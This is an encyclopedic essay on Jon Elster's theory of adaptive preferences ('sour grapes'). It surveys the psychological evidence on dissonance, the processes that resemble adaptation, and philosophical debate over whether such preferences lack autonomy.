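# Jon Elster's "Sour Grapes" and the theory of adaptive preferences

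## The question Elster asked

An adaptive preference is a want that has adjusted to what a person can get. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster named the idea in a 1982 paper on utilitarianism, the family of moral theories that rank actions and policies by the welfare they produce. Many modern utilitarians measure welfare by how far people get what they want. Elster asked why we should use that measure to judge a social arrangement when the arrangement itself may have helped shape what people want.

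A slightly different version of the paper became chapter III of a book, and both take their title from Aesop's fable. A hungry fox jumps for some grapes, cannot reach them, and concludes that they were probably sour anyway. Elster's chapter *Sour grapes* (1983, reissued 2016) opens with La Fontaine's French verses. In them, the fox calls the grapes too green and fit only for louts, and the poet asks whether this was not better than complaining.

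Suppose someone has to decide who gets the grapes and does so based on what everyone wants. The fox does not want any, so a utilitarian would see no loss in keeping them from him. Yet he thinks the grapes are sour only because he is convinced that he will not get them. His exclusion produced the preference that is then used to justify excluding him. Elster asks "why should individual want satisfaction be the criterion of justice and social choice" if the wants may come from a process that has already settled the matter.

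### Rankings, options and two kinds of utilitarianism

A preference ranking lists options from most to least wanted. Before he jumps, the fox ranks grapes first, blackberries second and going hungry last. The ranking gives only the order, not how much more he wants grapes than blackberries.

The feasible set contains the options a person can get or do. The vine is too high, so the fox can eat blackberries or go hungry, but he can't eat the grapes. Economists normally treat a person's ranking of options as independent of the feasible set. The ranking belongs to the person, the feasible set depends on things like prices, laws or the height of a vine, and the person chooses the highest-ranked option in the set. Elster starts with cases in which the feasible set changes the ranking.

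Ordinal utilitarians base social decisions only on people's rankings of the options, without measuring how strongly anyone wants anything or comparing satisfaction between people. If a town must choose between a park and a car park, and Ann prefers the park while Ben prefers the car park, an ordinal utilitarian knows only that they disagree. A third resident's ranking might create a majority. Cardinal utilitarians assume that they can measure satisfaction, compare it between people and add it up. If Ann would get 10 units from the park and 2 from the car park, and Ben would get 4 and 5, the park wins by 14 to 7.

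The difference matters once tastes change. If a crow also likes grapes, then after the fox's change of heart an ordinal utilitarian finds that the crow ranks grapes first and the fox ranks them last, so giving the crow the whole bunch looks like a plan nobody objects to. A cardinal utilitarian can also ask whether the fox, with his new tastes and his blackberries, is as satisfied as he would have been with his old tastes and the grapes. Elster thought that each version ultimately fails to deal with changing tastes, but for different reasons.

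### The argument's place in the book

In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) begins with the standard picture of action, in which a person chooses freely within constraints set by necessity. An earlier book, *Ulysses and the Sirens*, had examined what he calls precommitment, in which people choose their own constraints, as Ulysses did when he ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast. *Sour Grapes* examines the converse case, in which constraints shape the preferences behind a choice. He thought the two cases together were important enough to call for a fundamental revision of the standard theory.

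In the preface to the later book, Elster also writes that he had earlier been too enthusiastic about the idea that people can choose their own character. The second of the book's four chapters explains why, by discussing "states that are essentially by-products", which elude anyone who aims at them directly. For example, somebody who tries hard to be spontaneous will fail because of the trying. Chapter III, on sour grapes, is about wants that go astray, and chapter IV is about beliefs that do so, under the influence of a person's situation or interests.

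In Chapter I, Elster sets out the standards by which beliefs and desires can be faulted, separating a thin theory of rationality from a broad one. On the thin theory, rationality is consistency. A person's beliefs must not contradict one another, her preferences must not run in a circle (tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, cocoa over tea), and she must act in the way that best satisfies her desires, given her beliefs. A farmer who is certain that a neighbour has bewitched his cows, and who nails a charm over the barn door to protect them, can meet this standard. On the broad theory, it also matters how the beliefs and desires were formed. Beliefs should rest on sound judgment of the evidence, which the farmer's do not, and desires should meet a parallel standard that Elster calls autonomy.

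The fox is rational in the thin sense, because he prefers going without grapes to eating them, and he goes without. If anything is wrong with his preference, it is how he acquired it. The thin theory does not cover how preferences are acquired, and neither does ordinary utilitarianism, which takes wants as given.

### What makes a preference adaptive

Elster uses "sour grapes" and "adaptive preference formation" for the same process. An adaptive preference is one shaped, without the person intending it, by what is and is not feasible. The limits on what a person can have must cause the preference, so that different limits would have produced a different preference. A fox that has always preferred blackberries loses nothing when the grapes are out of reach, but its preference is not adaptive because the height of the vine did not cause it.

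The cause must also work, in Elster's phrase, behind the person's back. Stoics and Buddhists who deliberately train themselves to want less are practicing character planning, which he judges quite differently. The content of a preference therefore does not show whether it is adaptive. Two clerks may both think the top job is not worth having, and their preferences may differ only in their history, with one clerk having thought so for years and the other having started the week after the firm promoted somebody else.

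Elster observes that wanting many things one cannot have is hard to live with. He supposes that a drive relieves this strain by changing what a person wants, without the person consciously aiming at the change. His model for this drive is the reduction of cognitive dissonance, an idea from the American psychologist Leon Festinger. Festinger (1962), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, describes dissonance as the condition of someone who knows two things that do not fit together psychologically, such as "that toy is attractive" and "I am leaving it alone". He says dissonance pushes people to change an opinion or a behaviour until the two things fit, much as hunger pushes them to eat. When they can no longer change the behaviour, they have to change the opinion.

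### The psychological evidence

Elster mentions dissonance reduction as one example of a suitable mechanism, so his argument does not depend on Festinger's theory. But it does require that some process of this kind exists and is common enough to matter to a theory of justice. Psychologists have gathered a great deal of relevant evidence since the 1950s, though much of it is not about wants.

Festinger also discussed the fable. He noted that people commonly expect two opposite reactions to things out of reach, contempt and longing, and he reported an experiment by Elliot Aronson and James Carlsmith on when each occurs. Children of about four played with five toys and ranked them. The experimenter then left the room for ten minutes. He either took the child's second-favourite toy with him or left it on the table and forbade the child to play with it, under a mild or severe threat of punishment.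 No child disobeyed. Afterwards, the children under mild threat tended to like the toy less than before, while those under severe threat and those whose toy had been taken away tended to like it more.

In Festinger's explanation, a severe threat gives a child ample reason to leave a toy alone, so there is no dissonance to reduce. A mild threat gives too little reason, and the child reduces the dissonance by deciding that the toy is dull. This explains the article's remark that grapes are sourest "when they are in easy reach".

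This is awkward for Elster, because the experiment does measure wants, and the condition closest to the fox's, in which the toy is simply gone, produced the opposite of sour grapes. Elster calls this opposite a counteradaptive preference, meaning a preference for something because it is out of reach or forbidden. Festinger's article also contains a result that suits Elster better. When children are given one of two equally attractive toys and told that the other must go back to the store, most say they prefer the one they are keeping. They have not made a choice or resisted a temptation, and the toys differ only in availability. Still, the children may just grow fond of what they own, which is not the same as coming to want the other toy less because they cannot have it.

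Far more experiments deal with what happens after a choice. In an experiment by Jon Jecker that Festinger describes, high-school girls rated 12 hit records, chose one of two they had rated in the middle as a gift, and rated all 12 again. The chosen record's rating rose and the rejected one's fell only among girls who had received just the chosen record. Girls who had received both, or who were still waiting to hear whether they would, showed no systematic change, which suggests that losing the other record mattered.

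In 2010, Chen and Risen raised a statistical objection to experiments of this type. A girl who gives two records the same rating seldom likes them exactly equally. Her choice shows which one she already liked better, and her second set of ratings will tend to reflect that preference even if her tastes have not changed. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, therefore pooled 43 studies, with 2,191 participants, whose designs removed this problem. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and no evidence that selective publication explained it. So people's preferences do shift modestly to fit their circumstances, though the circumstance in these studies is the person's own choice, whereas the fox did not choose to go without the grapes.

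The largest study of dissonance to date had a less favourable result. It used induced compliance, a procedure in which people argue for a position they reject and psychologists measure whether their opinions shift towards it. The shift should be greater among people who felt free to refuse, since they cannot attribute their behaviour to the experimenter's orders. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) based its design on a 1983 experiment with 30 participants and a very large effect of 2.4 standard deviations. For the replication, 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, and the main analysis included 3,822 of them. In nearly all the laboratories, the unwelcome position was a rise in tuition fees. One group argued for it after being reminded that they could decline, another was simply told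 to argue for it, and a control group proposed other policies for the university to look into.

On a nine-point scale of agreement with the policy, the students who had heard the reminder averaged 2.60 and those under instruction averaged 2.66, which is almost the same. The reminder had worked as intended, since the first group reported feeling much freer to refuse (6.50 against 4.44, also out of nine). The control group averaged 2.14, so arguing against their own view had a small effect on students, about a quarter of a standard deviation, whether or not they felt free to refuse. Vaidis and colleagues acknowledge that some students may simply have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments. The students who argued for the policy did report more discomfort and inner conflict than the control group, but an exploratory analysis did not support the idea that this discomfort caused the change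 of opinion. That result matters more for Elster than the main finding does, because the drive he describes is supposed to work by relieving this kind of strain.

Critics blamed the design, and some pointed out that even the students instructed to argue for the policy had felt moderately free. Pauer and colleagues (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data and found that, among students who had argued for the policy, those who felt freer changed their attitudes more. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answered that people with strong views may both feel less free and change less, which would produce the same correlation. They also identified nine earlier studies whose low-choice groups had felt freer than those in the replication, but whose results were still counted as support for the theory. They agreed that their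 failed replication did not refute dissonance theory as a whole. The dispute matters only indirectly for adaptive preferences, because an attitude to tuition fees is a judgment about a policy, and the experiment took no option away from anyone.

A classic case study, also about beliefs, has held up less well. In 1954 Dorothy Martin predicted a great flood and promised her followers that flying saucers would rescue them. Festinger and two colleagues reported in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) that when the flood did not come, the group believed more firmly and began to seek converts. According to Kelly's *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Martin recanted, the group dissolved and the efforts to win converts stopped.

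Other psychologists have tested the fable more directly. Sjåstad, Baumeister and Ent (2020), in *Greener grass or sour grapes?*, ran six experiments with 1,304 people in Norway and the United States. The team describes the usual procedure in a Scientific American article, *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?* Participants took a practice round of a cognitive test and received false feedback that randomly placed them in the top or bottom 20 percent. They then predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, how happy they would feel about a top score on the real test. Those given bad feedback predicted less happiness than those given good feedback, and they played down the test's importance for their identity and future. People with a strong drive to achieve were the main exception.

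The team presents this "sour-grape effect" as consistent with Elster's idea. The fit is loose, because the study mainly measured how people expected to feel. When everyone later received a top score, the people who had been given bad feedback were as happy as the rest. They apparently still wanted to do well but had changed their belief about how success would feel. Playing down the test's importance is closer to a change in what they wanted, but their happiness at the top score makes it doubtful that this change was deep.

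Studies of political events avoid this difficulty by asking people how desirable an outcome is. Before the 2000 American presidential election, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour grapes, sweet lemons, and the anticipatory rationalization of the status quo*, gave 288 Democrats, Republicans and nonpartisans differing impressions of each candidate's chances. Across this study and a second one, people rated an outcome as more desirable the likelier it seemed, if they had some stake in it. This partly resembles what Elster describes, because people's evaluations changed with the prospects without their making a choice. It differs in that neither candidate's victory had yet been ruled out.

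Studies of real restrictions come closer to testing Elster's claim. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, reports three field studies, including one on a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco and one on a targeted smoking ban in Ontario. People knew in advance that the bans were coming, but rationalized them more once they had taken effect. Their attitudes therefore shifted when the feasible set shrank. But Laurin's participants were revaluing the ban itself. A San Franciscan could come to view it more favorably and still want bottled water as much as before, so a direct test of Elster's claim would have to measure whether people wanted the water less.

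## How adaptive preferences differ from similar changes of mind

Several processes can bring a person's wants into line with what she can get, and Elster's argument concerns only one of them. His 1982 paper compares adaptive preference formation with its opposite and then with five other processes that have similar causes or results. For each, he gives an example and a way to distinguish it from adaptive preference formation, though several of these tests work only some of the time.

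### Wanting what one does not have

Elster illustrates counteradaptive preferences with people who would rather live in London when they live in Paris, and in Paris when they live in London. Circumstances shape these people's wants, as they shape the fox's, but counteradaptive wants move away from what a person has, while adaptive ones move towards it. Elster adds in a footnote that such restlessness may be useful in a larger sense, since a moving target keeps people trying.

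It can also ruin them. Elster borrows an example from the German economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker about a person obsessed with novelty who accepts a series of trades. Suppose the goods are bread and wine, and at each step the person most wants more of whichever is scarcer.

| Bundle | Bread | Wine | Why the person accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 3/2 | |
| After one trade | 3/4 | 1/2 | Bread was scarcer, and it rises |
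| After two trades | 1/4 | 3/4 | Wine was scarcer, and it rises |
| After three trades | 3/8 | 1/4 | Bread was scarcer, and it rises |

Each trade raises the scarcer good by half and cuts the other by two-thirds. Every two trades therefore leave the person with half as much of both goods, and after ten trades she has 1/32 of what she started with, even though she welcomed every trade as an improvement.

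Elster also describes her opposite, a very conservative person who is offered the same bundles in reverse. He has 3/8 of bread and 1/4 of wine, and refuses to trade them for 1/4 of bread and 3/4 of wine. The trade would triple his wine, but he would lose some bread, the good he has more of. Elster considers this conservatism akin to adaptive preference change because the person overvalues whatever he has in abundance.

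Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, proved that conservatism of this general kind keeps people from going round in circles as the novelty-seeker can. He calls preferences adaptive when people tend to resist a change but, once it has happened, get used to their new position and resist leaving it. Under some technical assumptions, a series of steps that such people regard as improvements can never lead them back to where they began. After two trades, the novelty-seeker has half of everything, so a return to her first bundle would look like another improvement, and she could then start again. Von Weizsäcker uses the term more broadly than Elster does, since his theorem does not depend on whether people adjust without intending to.

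In *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, Mongin (1991) pointed out a flaw in the Paris and London example. The person can always leave one city for the other, so her feasible set is the same in both, and only her present state, the city she is in, has changed. The fox, by contrast, cannot get the grapes at all. Mongin thinks Elster should have asked separately whether a want depends on the person's state or on her options, and whether it moves towards them or away from them. In his view, the true counterpart of sour grapes is the saying that the grass is always greener on the other side of the fence.

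Elster partly anticipated this in the 1982 paper. He grants that it may be more natural to think of preferences as depending on a person's actual state, but he calls the distinction "only a conceptual one". He argues that living in the city is shorthand for having many kinds of city life to choose from, and living in the countryside for having many kinds of farming to choose from. This answer is reasonable when moving is difficult, but it does not work for a traveller who can leave whenever she likes, because her longing for London cannot come from London being out of reach.

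### Learning what one likes

Suppose a farm labourer earns less than a factory worker but prefers to stay in the countryside, perhaps because he likes being his own master. On the standard view, moving him to the city would make him worse off. Elster quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in 1975 that initial reluctance to move "does not imply a perpetual dislike", since people's preferences about where and how to live usually come from past experience. If the labourer moves and comes to prefer the city, his new preference would be adaptive if it came from growing used to city life and resigning himself to it, but not if it came from learning what city life is like.

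A man who moves from a farm to the city and comes to prefer it may have learned something or only adapted. Elster's test is to send him back to the farm. He should still prefer the city if he has learned something, but adapt again and prefer the farm if he has only adapted.

Elster admits that the test can fail in both directions. Some addictions survive a return to the old surroundings, even though addiction is not learning. A preference based on learning may also reverse, for instance when the person learns more about the alternatives. Mongin gives the example of a farmer who has worked in the city and goes back to the countryside full of nostalgia. He may be choosing with knowledge of both lives, or he may be returning out of old habit.

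The test also requires people to try both ways of life, and Elster has doubts about arranging this on a large scale. If children spent every second year in the countryside, they would eventually make a better-informed choice between town and country, but he thinks they would have "less substance as persons".

### Restricting one's own options

Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from precommitment, the strategy of Ulysses at the mast. In both cases people end up wanting what they have, but people who precommit restrict their options because of what they already want, whereas an adaptive preference is caused by the restriction. Elster illustrates the difference with couples deciding whether to marry. Some marry because they want a barrier that will stop them from leaving each other on a whim. Others refuse to marry because they want to be certain that they do not love each other merely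 for lack of an alternative.

This test works less well over time, because a restriction can begin to sustain the desire that led to it. Two people may marry because they love each other and, 20 years later, love each other only because divorce is difficult. To tell whether this has happened, one would have to know whether their feelings would have changed if divorce had been easier. Elster concludes that a couple probably cannot ensure both that they stay together for the right reasons and that they do not part for the wrong ones.

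Mongin adds the case of a soldier who asks for a posting to the front. Like Ulysses, he removes his own means of escape, and like the fox, he may then come to want what his situation allows. If he asked for the posting to become braver, he is also using adaptation to change his character, so three of Elster's categories apply to him at once.

### Whether the powerful shape what people want

The order of events matters in politics too. Elster draws on the French historian Paul Veyne's account of how subjects in classical antiquity came to glorify their rulers. On Elster's reading, this admiration followed their submission and did not cause it. Oppressed people may invent a justification for their oppression without being responsible for it.

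But the rulers may have helped create the justification. The social theorist Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that the supreme form of power is getting people to have the desires you want them to have. He thought this happens in ordinary ways, through control of information, the mass media and upbringing. If he is right, manipulation produces some of the wants that look adaptive.

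Elster replies that the argument could mean that rulers deliberately make their subjects content. Following Veyne, he finds this implausible, because he thinks rulers can inspire such attitudes only when they are not trying to. The argument could also mean that contentment exists because it benefits the rulers, but Elster objects that this benefit does not explain how their subjects came to be content. His own explanation is that frustration is dangerous for the rulers but "psychologically intolerable to the ruled", who become resigned because it brings them relief. He therefore distinguishes adaptation from manipulation by whether the process that produces the want starts inside the person or with somebody else.

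Elster's doubt about deliberate manipulation depends on the idea of states that are essentially by-products, which people cannot produce by aiming at them. In the book's second chapter, *States That Are Essentially By-Products*, Elster (1983) warns against two fallacies about these states. The moral fallacy is to try to produce such a state because it would be useful or desirable. The intellectual fallacy is to notice that the state exists and conclude that somebody set out to produce it. If political resignation is such a state, anyone who sees contented peasants and infers that their landlord plotted successfully to make them so commits the intellectual fallacy.

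In the second edition of his book, Lukes (2005) denied that resignation is a state of this kind. He saw no reason why people could not deliberately instil it in others, though he agreed that anyone who claims this has happened needs evidence. He also argued that power can shape desires without anyone intending it. Subjects' attitudes may benefit rulers through feedback mechanisms, he added, which would make the second reading respectable as well. In a preface published by Circus Bazaar (2025), he wrote that power belongs to agents but "may exist without being deliberately exercised".

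One case Lukes cites is hard to reconcile with Elster's view. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill argued that men wanted women to obey willingly and used "the whole force of education" to achieve this, so that girls learned from their earliest years that their ideal character was one of submission. A ruler who orders his subjects to be content will probably fail, but Mill's account makes it easy to see how bringing up children to expect little could work. Mongin observes that Elster never settles how far people can deliberately produce by-product states, and wavers between a general claim that this is impossible and examples that count against it.

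Another of Lukes's cases fits both views. He takes it from Sen, who cites a health survey from India in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Only 2.5% of widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5% of widowers, although women were considerably more deprived in health and nutrition. The widows were reporting beliefs about their health, not wants, and we cannot tell from their answers whether they had been taught to overlook their condition or had stopped noticing it because that was easier to bear.

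Adaptation and manipulation may also be at work in the same person. A landlord can keep a peasant poor without thinking about what the peasant wants, and the peasant can then stop wanting more because wanting more is painful. Lukes would be right that the peasant's resignation results from power, and Elster about how it developed. The distinction between adaptation and manipulation still holds, but Elster has not shown that manipulation is rare.

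### Changing one's wants on purpose

A person who notices her frustration and understands its source can turn to character planning, as the Stoics and Buddhists advise. She then acts on a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have, whereas the fox is moved only by a drive.

Elster returns to counteradaptive preferences to show that drives differ from second-order desires. Nobody would choose to want whatever is out of reach, so a second-order desire cannot explain such a want. It must come from a perverse drive that, as he puts it, has the person rather than the person having it.

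Elster also suggests that adaptation and planning differ in their results in two ways. First, people who adapt often become meeker than their situation requires, while a planner can in principle fit her wants exactly to her possibilities, or leave them a little higher if that suits her better. Second, adaptation usually lowers a person's opinion of what she cannot have, while planning aims to raise her opinion of what she can have. A man in an imperfect marriage may adapt by dwelling on the faults of the wise and beautiful women who rejected him, or he may plan by cultivating the good points of the woman who accepted him.

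Mongin doubts that either difference can do much to distinguish the two processes. The claim about overshooting sounds testable, but nobody had tested it, and mixed cases would make it hard to test. If the soldier at the front becomes excessively indifferent to danger, his case is no evidence either way, because both processes may have affected him.

Ordinary utility theory has no absolute zero point, so it gives no way to distinguish lowering the value of one option from raising the value of another. Suppose the fox begins by valuing grapes at 10 and blackberries at 6. If he comes to think less of grapes, the values might become 4 and 6. If he learns to appreciate blackberries, they might become 10 and 12. Either way, he now prefers blackberries by 2 points. Adding 6 to both numbers in the first pair gives the second pair, and since the zero point is arbitrary, the two pairs are equivalent.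 Elster believes the fox is better off getting 12 from his blackberries than 6, so he has to assume a fixed scale for comparing the fox's satisfaction in the two cases.

Elster says that, in general, only the way a want actually formed shows whether it came from adaptation or planning. Luc Bovens and Ben Colburn later tried to distinguish the two in other ways.

Character planning has its own limits. In his preface to the book, Elster calls it hubris to think that people can master their own souls. The philosopher Richard Holton, who wrote a preface to the 2016 edition, distinguishes two ways in which trying can defeat itself. Trying to be spontaneous fails because of what spontaneity is, whereas trying to fall asleep makes things worse for most insomniacs because of how human beings happen to be built. He leaves open where trying to relax or to be modest belongs. Somebody who works hard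 at not caring about a lost job may have the insomniac's problem, since the effort keeps the job on her mind.

### Changing one's beliefs instead

An employee who does not get a promotion he badly wanted may decide that his superiors fear his ability, decide that the top job is not worth having anyway, or rearrange his life to enjoy the leisure that his less prestigious job allows. Elster calls these responses rationalisation, adaptive preference change and character planning, respectively. Rationalisation and wishful thinking change how a person sees the situation, while adaptation changes how much he values the options. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen if the employee learned that his superiors do not fear him. He could no longer console himself with that belief, but he could still think that the top job was not worth having.

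A belief that comes from wishful thinking may be true, so there are not always facts to correct. Elster imagines a man who has good reasons to believe he is about to be promoted but would have believed it without them, which means they are not why he holds the belief. As with adaptive preferences, one has to know how the belief arose to recognize it as wishful thinking. Elster also uses this case to distinguish wishful thinking from self-deception, since a self-deceiver hides a truth from himself and this man has no truth to hide.

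Under this distinction, the fox may not have an adaptive preference. The grapes he calls too green in La Fontaine's poem are apparently ripe, with red skins. He is mistaken about them, but he may like ripe grapes as much as ever. Holton therefore says that the title case illustrates the problem "slightly inaccurately". A better example would be a fox who knew the grapes were sweet but no longer wanted them, or who positively wanted not to eat them.

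Elster knew that the fable of the fox and the grapes is mainly about a convenient false belief. He says in the 1982 paper that the fox in the French version is deluded about the grapes, in the same way as people who think the grass is greener elsewhere. He opens the book's chapter on sour grapes with a remark by the French economist Serge Kolm, who says that the fox's words would be good Buddhism if he had not relied on an illusion about the object. A Buddhist would instead expose the illusion in the desire. The fox does add that the grapes are fit only for louts, which is closer to a change in what he values.

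### Promotion in the American army

In the short run, wishful thinking and adaptation both make frustration easier to bear. Elster thinks they may have opposite effects in the long run, and he illustrates this with *The American Soldier*, a 1949 study of the US Army by the sociologist Samuel Stouffer and his colleagues. Soldiers were less satisfied with their promotion chances in the branches where those chances were better.

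The sociologist Robert Merton attributed the greater frustration where promotion is more common to excessive hopes. When many soldiers rise, the others expect to rise too, and more of them are disappointed. Stouffer's own explanation was that soldiers compare themselves with their comrades, so a soldier who has not been promoted minds less when most of the others haven't been either. Elster proposes a release from adaptation. Soldiers stop wanting promotion where it is rare or arbitrary. Once it becomes frequent enough and depends on rules that apply to everyone, they allow themselves to want it again, and those who miss out are frustrated. Elster thinks a utilitarian can dismiss frustration more easily when it comes from a false belief, as in Merton's explanation, than when it comes from wanting more, as in his own.

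The French sociologist Raymond Boudon offered an explanation that doesn't require anyone to be mistaken. Better chances tempt more people to compete, and the number of losers can grow faster than the number of prizes. Berger, Diekmann and Wehrli (2024) illustrate this in *Does Improved Upward Social Mobility Foster Frustration and Conflict?* with a model of 20 people. Winners receive $2, losers $0.55, and anyone who stays out $1. With one prize, the model predicts that about three people will compete and two will lose. With seven prizes, competing pays about $1.06 on average even if everybody enters, so everybody should, and 13 people lose. With 15 prizes, only five lose.

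Real people did not behave this way. When the team ran the game with 2,114 Americans, in groups of six or 20, the share of losers fell steadily as the number of prizes rose. Too many people competed when prizes were scarce, and too few when they were plentiful. Berger and Diekmann (2015) had run three earlier laboratory experiments, reported in *The Logic of Relative Frustration*, in which the share of losers stayed constant or rose only slightly. Frustration did increase with opportunity when they counted every participant's comparisons with the others, not just the number of losers, which gives some support to Stouffer's explanation.

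None of this tests Elster's proposal, because people who compete briefly for a few dollars have not had years of poor prospects in which to stop wanting the prize. To test it properly, researchers would have to ask soldiers how much they wanted promotion and, separately, how likely they thought it was. If Elster is right, soldiers in branches where promotion is slow should want it less, whereas on Merton's account they need only expect it less. The two answers might still be hard to separate, because Elster suggests that people want an improvement more when they think it likely, and that wishful thinking also leads them to think it more likely because they want it.

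## Why the origin of a preference might count against it

Every preference has causes, and most of them lie outside the control of the person who has it. People get their taste in food from their parents' cooking, and some owe their careers to a chance meeting. If preferences like these deserve respect, Elster has to explain why a preference deserves less when a lack of options caused it. He answers that adaptive preferences are not autonomous. In the book, he explains this by drawing on "a long-standing controversy over the meaning of freedom".

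### Freedom and the loss of desires

Some philosophers define freedom as being able to do what one wants. On that definition, the British philosopher Isaiah Berlin objected, "I could increase freedom as effectively by eliminating desires as by satisfying them". A prisoner who no longer wanted to leave his cell would be as free as one who could leave. Berlin therefore gave less weight to what people actually want and more to how many important things they could do, including things they might only come to want later.

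Elster quotes Berlin in the 1982 paper and thinks the objection treats different cases as one. Berlin writes of "conditioning" people until they lose a desire, which is manipulation. Elster agrees that satisfying their remaining desires would not make these people free, and he thinks the same of people whose wants have adapted without their awareness. But nobody manipulates a Stoic who trains himself to want only what he can get, and Elster is willing to call him free. Elster defines a free person as one who is free to do everything he autonomously wants to do.

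This definition needs an account of autonomous wants, and Elster admits he cannot give one. He can list many processes that produce wants in the wrong way, but he isn't confident that a want produced by none of them is autonomous. So he looks for evidence that a want is at least not adaptive.

The best evidence that necessity did not produce a preference is that the person is free to act otherwise and knows it. If a woman wants to stay in her village and knows she could leave, she may still have bad reasons for staying, but her wish did not come from necessity. Wanting other things she can't have is weaker evidence. Suppose she cannot leave, but longs for a piano she will never be able to afford. Her wants do not generally shrink to fit her options, which is some reason to trust her wish to stay. The reason is not strong, because she could have adapted to being unable to leave but not to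 lacking a piano.

Elster concludes that a person's freedom depends on the number and importance of the things she wants to do, is free to do and is free not to do. If two people want and can do the same things, the one who could also refrain from them is freer. Likewise, if one of them has more unsatisfied wants, that person is freer, or at least more likely to be free. Elster knows this sounds paradoxical, since being unable to do something is hardly a form of freedom, but he counts the unsatisfied wants only as evidence about the satisfied ones.

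Economists who use people's preferences to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer face a similar problem. One proposed remedy is to count only reasonable preferences. *Adaptive Preferences, Self-expression and Preference-based Freedom Rankings* (2024) argues that no remedy is needed if the rankings use all-things-considered preferences to judge whether having an option contributes to a person's self-expression. For instance, a woman who has given up wanting to stand for parliament might still care a great deal that she is allowed to.

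Elster's evidence is harder to apply to welfare. People can nearly always decline to consume something, so the freedom to refrain is weak evidence that they want it. He can say only that adaptation becomes less likely as a person's feasible set grows and as her wants go further beyond it. It is suspicious if what she wants most in the world happens to be one of the few things she can get. But the same would be true of a successful Stoic, and Elster wants to recognize him without knowing his history, which is usually unavailable.

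### Preferences that reverse

Elster tentatively suggests a condition that autonomous preferences should meet. Let R1 be a person's preferences when her feasible set is S1, and R2 her preferences when it is S2. There should be no two options x and y, feasible or not, such that she strictly prefers x to y under R1 and y to x under R2. A change in what is feasible may turn a strict preference into indifference, or indifference into a strict preference, but it should not reverse a strict preference.

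Elster illustrates a violation with a man who enters a prison camp. While the man is free, he would rather be a civilian than a prisoner, and a prisoner than a guard. In the camp, he can no longer be a civilian, and he now ranks guard first, civilian second and prisoner last.

| Pair | Preferred while free | Preferred inside the camp | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian or prisoner | Civilian | Civilian | No |
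| Civilian or guard | Civilian | Guard | Yes |
| Prisoner or guard | Prisoner | Guard | Yes |

Either reversal would violate the condition. In both situations the man's favourite option is one he can have, but Elster does not treat that alone as a sign of adaptation. If the man had become indifferent between being a civilian and a prisoner, and still ranked both above being a guard, Elster would have credited him with "a truly Stoic mastery of self".

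The condition allows milder changes. When the fox loses the grapes, he may come to like blackberries just as much. He may stop caring whether red grapes are better than green ones, because he will be eating neither. If he used to be indifferent between two kinds of berry, he may develop a preference now that he lives on them. But if he has always preferred raspberries to strawberries, Elster sees no reason why losing the grapes should make him prefer strawberries. Elster makes the same objection about a farm labourer who moves to the city and then reverses his ranking of kinds of farming, now favouring the mechanised work he used to rank last.

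This condition is both too lenient and too strict as a test of where preferences come from. A fox whose love of grapes faded into indifference without his noticing would pass, while a fox who deliberately taught himself to prefer blackberries would fail. Preferences reversed by learning would fail too, and even the prisoner may have learned something, since he now knows what prisoners endure. The condition is most convincing for pairs such as the raspberries and strawberries, where the lost option is unrelated to the preference that reverses.

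### Influences that must stay hidden

In 2011 the philosopher Ben Colburn argued that Elster had not explained what autonomy is. Elster treats wants as autonomous if they don't come from bad processes. But we need to know what autonomy is to decide which processes are bad, so the account is circular. Colburn also objected that Elster had no principled way to condemn the fox while approving of the Stoic.

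Colburn himself attributes adaptive preferences to covert influence, meaning that the person cannot be aware of what explains the preference. The fox can't comfortably tell himself that he dislikes the grapes because they are too high. Their height is no fault in the grapes, and admitting that it caused his dislike would spoil the consolation. A Stoic can say that he trained himself not to want grapes because he could not reach them, without having to change his attitude. Colburn thinks covert influence is bad because it compromises people's independence in deciding what to care about.

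Colburn's account gives Elster the principled distinction he lacked, and explains why it matters that adaptation happens without a person's awareness. It also shifts the focus somewhat, from adaptation to covert influence. A hidden advertisement can influence people without changing their options, and a person can knowingly adapt to her options. In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) reports that a referee raised the second point, and suggests reading Colburn charitably, as explaining what is wrong with some adaptive preferences.

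But Bruckner denies that Colburn has shown anything wrong with such preferences. He distinguishes causal reasons, which explain how somebody came to have a preference, from justificatory reasons, which count in its favour. Colburn had considered a person who learns what really caused her preference for ice cream and keeps it anyway. Suppose the cause was a hidden advertisement. She did not know the causal reason, but she may always have had a good justificatory reason, which is that ice cream tastes nice. Bruckner thinks Colburn's discussion may conflate the two kinds of reason. He adds that Colburn overlooks the difference between what started a preference and what sustains it. The advertisement may explain why she first wanted ice cream but not why she still wants it.

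One way to repair Colburn's account is to add what Bruckner calls a repudiation condition, so that covert influence spoils a preference only if the person would reject the preference on learning about the influence. Bruckner sees signs that Colburn is sympathetic to this. The drawback is that the verdict then depends on what the person would think later, and the hidden origin matters only if learning about it would change her mind.

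### Endorsing a preference afterwards

Bruckner had already defended a view of this kind in 2009. As Breakey summarises it in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it, whether or not she ever does so. She need not have acquired it autonomously, as long as it could be "autonomously retained". In his reply to Colburn, Bruckner says he would now make it more explicit that she must reflect on both what she prefers and how she came to prefer it.

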